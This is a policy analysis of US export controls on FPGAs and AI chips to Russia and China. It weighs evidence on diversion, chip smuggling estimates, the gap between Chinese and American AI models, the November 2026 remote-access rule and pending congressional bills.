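The finding is weaker evidence about FPGAs, because none of the dated parts Yurchenko describes is an FPGA. Timing chips and diodes are much easier to divert than a $4,000 FPGA, though an old, cheap FPGA like the one in the Azart radio is probably diverted in much the same way as the diode was.

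Defenders of the controls can cite Russia's trade with India as evidence that serious enforcement works. In 2023 Russia imported roughly $1–10 million a month of Tier 3.A goods, which include electronic components and navigation equipment, from India. The monthly figure had reached $137 million by August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues report that in July a senior US Treasury official had allegedly written to India's banks, hinting at penalties for those that financed such trade.

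The letter may not have caused all of this drop. Dell servers worth $300 million went from India to Russia within five months of 2024. If customs counted them in this tier, the drop may partly reflect the end of one very large order.

A wider study, *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that the EU's bans raised the cost of trading these goods by only 19%, far less than a fully enforced ban would. After enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries increased in early 2024, exports fell to 8% of their pre-war level. This suggests that the weakness lay more in enforcement than in the idea of a ban. But the Geran-4's parts left their factories two years later, so the tighter enforcement has evidently not reached small, cheap components.

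Russia's substitutes have also improved, though not for FPGAs. The jam-resistant antennas in the Geran drones first came from China, and a factory in Tatarstan now assembles them, according to the Ukrainian news site ForUA. YAC News reports that by May 2026 Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the older Geran-2, while American parts still made up more than 70% in the two newer jet models. This may be because Russian engineers design a new weapon around the Western parts they know, then replace what they can once production is under way.

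### China's own FPGA makers

Chinese companies sell substitute FPGAs. JW Insights, a Chinese market research firm, names Pango, Anlogic, Gowin, Fudan Microelectronics and Hercules as the main makers.

| Maker | Main FPGA products | Process for the more advanced products |
|---|---|---|
| Pango | Titan, Logos and Compact | 28 nm |
| Anlogic | SALPHOENIX; SALDRAGON, which adds processors | 28 nm |
| Gowin | LittleBee and Arora | 22 nm |
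| Fudan | Large FPGAs, and FPGAs with processors | 28 nm |

Xilinx was making FPGAs at 28 nanometres in 2011, and AMD's newest ones use a 7-nanometre process. Fudan's largest 28-nanometre FPGA has about 700,000 logic cells, a thirteenth as many as the VU19P. But it has up to 80 transceivers at 13.1 Gb/s each, for a total of 1,048 Gb/s, twice the limit in 3A001.a.7. A Chinese company that can't get a licence for an American FPGA just over the limit can therefore buy a domestic one with similar transceiver bandwidth, if it is willing to adapt its designs.

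The chip is also far more capable than the twenty-year-old Xilinx part in the Kh-101 missile. If Russian designers moved to Chinese FPGAs, the American controls would matter much less to them. So far they seem to prefer Western chips. Kossek and Stewart found that Chinese brands made up less than 10% of Russia's Tier 1 imports.

Some of the Chinese makers' growth may have come from a growing market rather than from the controls. An undated market report republished by NetEase cites Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy, as valuing China's FPGA market at 6.55 billion yuan in 2016 and 15.03 billion in 2020, with a forecast of 33.22 billion for 2025. Foreign suppliers held more than 80% of the market at the time. If Chinese makers had kept a constant 20% share and the forecast had held, their sales would have grown from 3 billion yuan in 2020 to 6.6 billion in 2025 without taking any customers from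 AMD or Altera. Only growth beyond that could be a sign that customers were switching to Chinese chips, and even then lower prices or government support might explain the switch, rather than the controls.

Company results are mixed evidence on whether the controls work. According to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics' *Results Announcement for the Half-Year Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), the company's revenue rose 21% to 2.23 billion yuan in that half-year, and its total profit rose from 173 million to 893 million yuan. But besides FPGAs, the company sells memory, security chips and chips for electricity meters. Profit also grew much faster than revenue, so something other than FPGA sales has probably changed, such as prices or write-downs.

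Revenue at Anlogic, which depends much more on FPGAs, fell from about 1.04 billion yuan in 2022 to about 650 million in 2024. The United States tightened its chip controls most during those years. If the controls were shifting Chinese sales to local makers, Anlogic should have been one of the first to benefit. Pango and Gowin publish much less about their sales.

Another way to look for an effect is to compare large FPGAs with small ones. The technical limits mostly apply to large FPGAs, so the controls should help Chinese makers most in the market for large chips. Fudan's large chips fit this pattern. Gowin's new products for 2026 are small and medium FPGAs, according to a company announcement that tokenanalyst copied into *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. Customers who choose those over Lattice's are presumably attracted by the price or worried about what the United States might restrict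 next.

The controls' effect on China's drive for self-reliance in chips is the hardest to measure. An essay in American Affairs disputes the common view that China has always pursued self-reliance, and argues that competition with the United States now drives the effort. If so, the controls created some of the rivals that now threaten American sales, rather than only speeding up the growth of an industry China would have built anyway.

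The controls also hold the same companies back. Li's *From FPGA to AI* reports that BIS put Fudan on the Entity List in September 2025 with a "Footnote 4" designation. This applies a version of the foreign direct product rule, which can cut a company off from foreign factories. Fudan still grew afterwards. It spent about 1.07 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, nearly 27% of its revenue, and names domestic substitution as one of its priorities. In Jiemian's *China's chipmakers showcase packaging, FPGA progress at Shanghai fair*, Anlogic's marketing director said that the company's chips are used at scale in communications, factories and lidar, but that China still has no chipmaker on a par with the American giants.

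The controls have probably increased demand for the largest Chinese FPGAs and for chips in government and military equipment, but these figures don't support any particular percentage.

### Counting smuggled AI chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most careful estimate of AI chip smuggling. It puts the total smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second.) The estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

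Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled into China in two ways. One starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected a dozen cases from indictments and news reports, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about 25% of the total, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

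The other method starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then added an amount for buyers who don't use sellers. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, or 117,000 chips in total. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with random values from each range and averaged the results.

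The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the detection rate. Suppose investigators have found 150,000 H100-equivalents that reached China. If they detect 10% of smuggling, the total is 1.5 million. At 25% it is 600,000, and at 80% it is under 190,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that there isn't enough evidence to determine which rate is right. Tax evasion is also only a loose comparison for chip smuggling, since a tax office has a file on everyone it might investigate.

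Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. The larger is the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, in which prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers reached China, although other passages of the indictment imply that most did. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The remaining 50,000 could be in China or in a warehouse in Malaysia, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China. But scaling up from these two cases also assumes that a good deal of smuggling on that scale remains hidden, and cases this large are probably the easiest to detect.

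The agreement between the two methods gives only limited support to their results, because they share some cases and much of the same journalism. Earlier estimates add little independent support. The think tank CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI based its black-market method on that work. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, also started from the CNAS figure.

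Smuggling on this scale can support opposite conclusions about the controls. Critics can argue that the controls have failed if a third of China's computing power was smuggled, or most of it on the upper estimate. Defenders can argue that China's total is still small. Epoch AI says that the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled are about 3% of the world's stock. If they are a third of China's computing power, China has roughly 9% of the world's, including legal imports and domestic chips. It is hard to believe that China, with its money and engineers, would have only 9% if it could have bought chips freely.

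Prices support the case for the controls less than one might expect. Epoch AI notes that resellers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese buyer with a fixed budget would get between half and two-thirds as many chips. But Nvidia's H20, which Washington allowed China to buy, cost even more per unit of computing power. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at about $82,000 each. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, or $36,000 if the reseller doubled the price. This comparison understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it better at running models than its raw computing power suggests. Still, the price difference helps explain why smuggling was profitable.

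### What the gap between AI models can show

If the controls work as intended, Chinese AI models should be worse than they would be otherwise. The usual evidence is how far they trail American models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

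Critics of the controls have a strong argument. After four years of restrictions, a Chinese company can match what the leading American companies were selling three months earlier. Any military benefit from such a short lead is small, and the controls have reduced American sales and made a competitor more determined.

Defenders would reply that without the controls the gap might have been zero, or China might have been ahead. The gap reflects every difference between the two countries, not only their access to chips. Chinese companies can read published research, learn from the outputs of American models, use smuggled chips, or rent computing power abroad. A three-month gap could therefore mean that chips matter less than Washington thinks, which would be a reason to drop the controls. It could also mean that chips matter a great deal and Chinese companies got enough of them anyway, which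 would be a reason to enforce the controls better.

Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as Kimi. Export controls don't keep Amazon from buying chips, so something else must explain its gap, and part of Kimi's gap could also have causes other than export controls.

The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. American companies keep stronger models for their own use, and Chinese companies may too. If progress is speeding up, a gap measured in months can stay the same while the difference in ability grows.

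A benchmark measures one model at its best, whereas compute denial is meant to limit a company's total computing capacity. A company can put most of its chips into a single training run and produce an impressive model, then have too few left to serve its customers or try out new ideas. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, wrote that the H200 sales approved by the United States could relieve China's short-term shortage of computing power, which implies that the shortage was real. Better evidence would be how often Chinese companies ration their services, how many experiments they can run and how long they wait for chips, but they have little reason to publish this information.

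## How far controls should reach into AI training hardware

The United States has restricted hardware for training AI models since 2022. The dispute is now about how powerful a chip must be before it needs a licence, which countries can buy it freely, and whether a Chinese company that rents a chip abroad should face the same limits as one that buys it. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the Biden administration announced the original policy on 7 October 2022, five weeks after news broke that it was restricting Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips.

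BIS has barely changed the performance limits since it revised them in October 2023. Changes to the controls in 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned destinations and customers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere. Under the rule, eighteen close partners, such as Japan, Britain and Germany, could keep buying almost freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained barred. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, got a quota of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre companies could exceed the quota, and small orders didn't count towards it.

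The rule also controlled exports of AI model weights for the first time. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 140 times the number used to train Llama 3.1 8B.

A quota limits diversion without anyone having to identify smugglers, because a country that receives 50,000 chips can't divert more than 50,000. But most of the countries with quotas had no record of diverting chips. Chip companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the administration promised a replacement but had not fully settled what it would contain. The rule had also restated some of BIS's older guidance, and for the next 18 months exporters couldn't be sure how much of that guidance still applied. BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

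### Selling the H200 to China

In January 2026, BIS loosened the controls on China itself. It had been reviewing applications to sell AI chips there with a presumption of denial. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that were already on sale in the United States and had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China |
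|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The notice gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is just under the TPP limit. BIS seems to have chosen the products first and then set the limits to fit them. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

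The notice also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American users had received a million H200s, for example, 500,000 could go to China. That would add about a quarter to the Chinese computing stock implied by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects to the policy because the sales would give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get and help it build better frontier models.

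The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it should refuse a licence, so the company could have a better chance of getting one for a data centre in China.

### Renting chips outside China

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley, explains why Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could let a company in Beijing use chips that required a licence to ship to Beijing.

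The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by controlling the chips instead of the computing service. It requires a licence for the chips when a data centre will supply companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau with a "significant" volume of computing power, meaning more than 12 million TPP in total.

Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 4,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing:

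1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million

This is over the threshold, so the supplier needs a licence. If the operator rented out only 700, the total would be 11.1 million and this part of the rule would not apply.

Morrison Foerster reports that the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they work as one, so the operator could not avoid it by dividing the 1,000 chips between two such sites. Two unrelated operators with 500 chips each might both stay below it. That arrangement would be little use for training one large model, because the two halves would have to exchange gradients constantly, and a connection good enough for this would probably make the sites linked. It would work much better for running a finished model, since the customer could split requests between the two sites.

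The Beijing company couldn't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and exporters to investigate both direct and indirect ownership.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems leaves more room for evasion. A Chinese video-app company could rent any number of H100s to recommend clips to its users. It could also use those chips overnight to train a language model, and the data centre's operator would have to detect the change in use.

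The rule also applies if the Malaysian operator rents only to Japanese customers at first and signs up the Beijing company two years later. The operator itself then needs a licence. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews these applications case by case.

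Even without a Chinese customer, the 4,000 chips would need a licence because Malaysia is one of five countries (with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). It covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still come under the data-centre rule if it rented 1,000 H100s to the Beijing company.

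The 12 million threshold seems reasonable for separating everyday use from large-scale training. With 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a company could train a model like Llama 3.1 8B in about four weeks. Training a model that needed a thousand times as much computation would take the same chips 76 years.

The legal basis is less secure. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals "contestable", presumably because BIS had said for years that providing remote computing was not an export. Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

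BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before with a BIS rule.

### What Chinese developers expect

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

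If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its newest one is three months old on average, and if it releases one every 12 months, the average age is six months. The slower schedule alone would add about three months to Kimi's average lag behind the best closed models, roughly doubling the current gap. But Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the November rule allows rentals below the threshold and may allow larger ones under licence.

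Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November 2026 but missed the date. The new rule could push the release into 2027. According to The Business Times, however, part of the existing delay came from American companies' efforts to stop distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the answers of better American ones.

Falling rental prices may be a sign that Chinese demand for overseas chips was large. The Business Times reports that an hour on Nvidia's B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 a few weeks later, a fall of 7%. It also reports that Asian data centres are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. New chips coming into service could also explain some of the fall.

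### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
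- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

The Overwatch ban would change little at first, because BIS's default is already to refuse Blackwell sales to China. Its main effect would be to limit the president's freedom to bargain, since an act of Congress would be much harder to trade away than the 2025 restriction on chip design software was. Senate Democrats were already worried about such a deal in September 2026, when they pressed President Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

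The bills have support from both parties. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, backs all three, and its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to include them in the defence bill. On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. Opponents include Tiahrt (2026), whose *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* argues for keeping chip controls out of the bill to avoid harming the American chip industry.

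Nvidia's position seems to have changed. In 2025 it successfully lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, a measure similar to the Overwatch Act. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Jim Banks, who champions the Overwatch Act, suggested that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now supported it. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips for government audits.

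### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Supporters of tighter limits think that fewer chips will make Chinese models weaker. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Scott said at the same hearing that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued at greater length for denying China computing power in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

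Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales in a July 2025 CNBC interview, saying the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia chief Jensen Huang has long favoured wider sales, and he told senators that America must win the global AI race, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who want them.

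The cost in lost sales looks smaller than it did. China, including Hong Kong, brought Nvidia $17.1 billion in the financial year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. At that rate it would make $9.6 billion there in a year, while its total sales have more than doubled. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

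While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia doesn't necessarily lose a sale when it can't sell a chip to China, because someone else will buy it. The supply condition on H200 sales reflects this scarcity. The loss would become more serious if supply caught up with demand. The MATCH Act might cost more, though partly for an ally, because the Dutch equipment maker ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

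Lutnick's argument about dependence has a sound basis in software. Chinese engineers who have written programs for Nvidia chips must adapt them to run on Huawei's, and many would rather not. But China's government can force them to switch. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut off the supply, and each threat to do so gives Chinese companies another reason to switch.

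The better argument for wider sales is that a ban removes Huawei's strongest competitor from a large market. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says Huawei surprised Washington in September 2023 with a phone containing a 7-nanometre chip made in China, although US controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from going below 14 or 16 nanometres. SemiAnalysis has estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip does about 780 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or nearly 80% of an H100's.

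How much a ban helps Huawei depends on whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits its output. In June 2025, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of these were 910Cs, they would equal about 158,000 H100s in TPP. If Huawei could already sell every chip it could make, exporting H200s would have added to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. This favours restrictions while Chinese production falls well short of demand, but the case weakens as production grows.

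### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so some people doubt that hardware limits can stay effective. Their best recent example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that it came close to the leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little computing power.

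Kimi K3 may not be a good example if the White House is right about how Moonshot built it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip barred from sale to Chinese companies, and of using others in Thailand. He said Moonshot had probably trained its models on them. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he also accused the company of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment.

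Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers replied that there was no evidence for the distillation claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Their objection does not address the claim about the GB300s. If that claim is true, K3 shows that Chinese engineers can do a great deal with the best American chips, but it gives little indication of how they would manage without them.

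A simple calculation shows what better algorithms do to compute denial. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, and a Chinese developer has a tenth of the computing power of its American rival. The time it needs to match what the rival can do today is

log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years

By then the American company has also used the better algorithms, and it still has ten times the computing power. Amodei's essay similarly argues that companies use their efficiency gains to train more capable models, so having more chips remains an advantage.

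Whether this justifies compute denial depends on which danger the United States wants to prevent. If the danger is that China's armed forces will have better AI than America's, a lasting lead is valuable, and better algorithms don't remove it. But some of the dangers BIS lists, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, may require only a certain level of capability. Once algorithms are efficient enough, a developer can reach that level with the chips it has, however far ahead the Americans are. On these illustrative numbers, controls would delay that by about two years, which might be enough time to prepare defences, but only if someone uses it to do so.

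### Allied cooperation

The controls depend on other countries, which own many of the data centres and make some of the equipment. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules, described American policy as a bet that industry and partners would eventually stop resisting.

That assumption failed under the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule is easier for most partners to accept because it adds a destination requirement for five countries instead of setting quotas for most of the world. But under it, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, and companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List.

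Malaysia has shown some willingness to cooperate and plans to alert its data centres about companies on US blacklists, according to The Business Times. The weakness of naming five countries is that Chinese customers can look for chips in others. India, the source of the 1,111 Dell servers that went to Russia, is not one of the five. The data-centre rule applies everywhere, but to enforce it BIS would have to find out about the customers, and it has only 25 enforcement officials overseas.

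The MATCH Act would require more of close allies than the November rule does, giving the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. During negotiations, legislators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for US permission. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and its restrictions on rare earths have already won concessions from Washington.

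Equipment controls are probably worth more of this diplomatic effort than further limits on chips, because they affect how soon China can replace the chips it can't buy. They are also the controls the United States is least able to impose alone.

### Extending the limits to weaker chips

In October 2023, BIS extended its limits to the slower chips that Nvidia was selling to China because it thought they offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). *Where the Chips Fall* gives a reason to extend the limits further. In the original controls, BIS underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of less powerful chips, an approach CSIS calls inefficient but effective.

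Suppose BIS dropped the density and data-centre conditions in 3A090 and required a licence for every chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more. The table shows some chips near that level and how many of each would match the total TPP of 1,000 H100s.

| Chip | TPP | Needed to match 1,000 H100s | Typical civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 8,000 | Gaming computers |
| AMD VE2802 (FPGA with AI engines) | 1,690 | 9,400 | Cars, robots, medical equipment |
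| Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin | About 1,100 | 14,400 | Robots and drones |
| AMD VU13P (FPGA) | 591 | 26,800 | Telecoms and network equipment |

Of the four, the gaming card is the most plausible substitute for an H100. At its launch price of $549, 8,000 of them would cost $4.4 million, compared with about $39 million for 1,000 H100s in servers. But each card has only 12 gigabytes of memory, so the 8-billion-weight model discussed earlier would need 11 cards just to hold the data that training stores for each weight. The cards also exchange data much more slowly than H100s. They could run small models cheaply, but would be very difficult to use for training a large one.

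Controlling gaming cards would therefore have some benefit, but it would place a heavy burden on buyers and on BIS. Tens of millions of people buy graphics cards each year, as do film studios, architects and universities. BIS already struggles to track far smaller numbers of expensive servers.

Controlling FPGAs with AI engines would gain almost nothing. The VE2802 has a memory bandwidth of only about 100 gigabytes a second, so it would take more than 30 of them to match one H100 at generating text for a single user. A Chinese developer that couldn't get Nvidia's chips would do much better with Huawei's than with these FPGAs.

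FPGAs this powerful usually need a licence for China already, so the extension would mainly affect buyers elsewhere. A company in Singapore or Malaysia that builds medical scanners or factory robots would need a licence to buy a part it can now buy without one. It might wait months for the licence, or redesign its product around a chip from a supplier outside American control. Lowering the limit far enough to include the VU13P would also affect makers of telecoms equipment.

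Lower limits would also be a clumsy way to keep AI chips out of weapons. The Jetson Orin recovered from a Russian cruise missile is below 1,600, and a limit low enough to cover it would start to affect ordinary computers. The rules on destinations and military buyers can already cover such chips, whatever their performance.

If BIS is worried about large numbers of weaker chips, it could count them at the data centres that use them. The November rule's data-centre total includes only chips under 3A090, but BIS could add every AI accelerator and large FPGA to it without changing the limits on individual chips. A data centre would then need about 6,100 RTX 5070s or 7,100 VE2802s to reach 12 million TPP. No gamer, hospital or robot maker would come near those numbers. The change would not affect data centres inside China, where a buyer could collect gaming cards a few at a time and no American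 inspector could count them.
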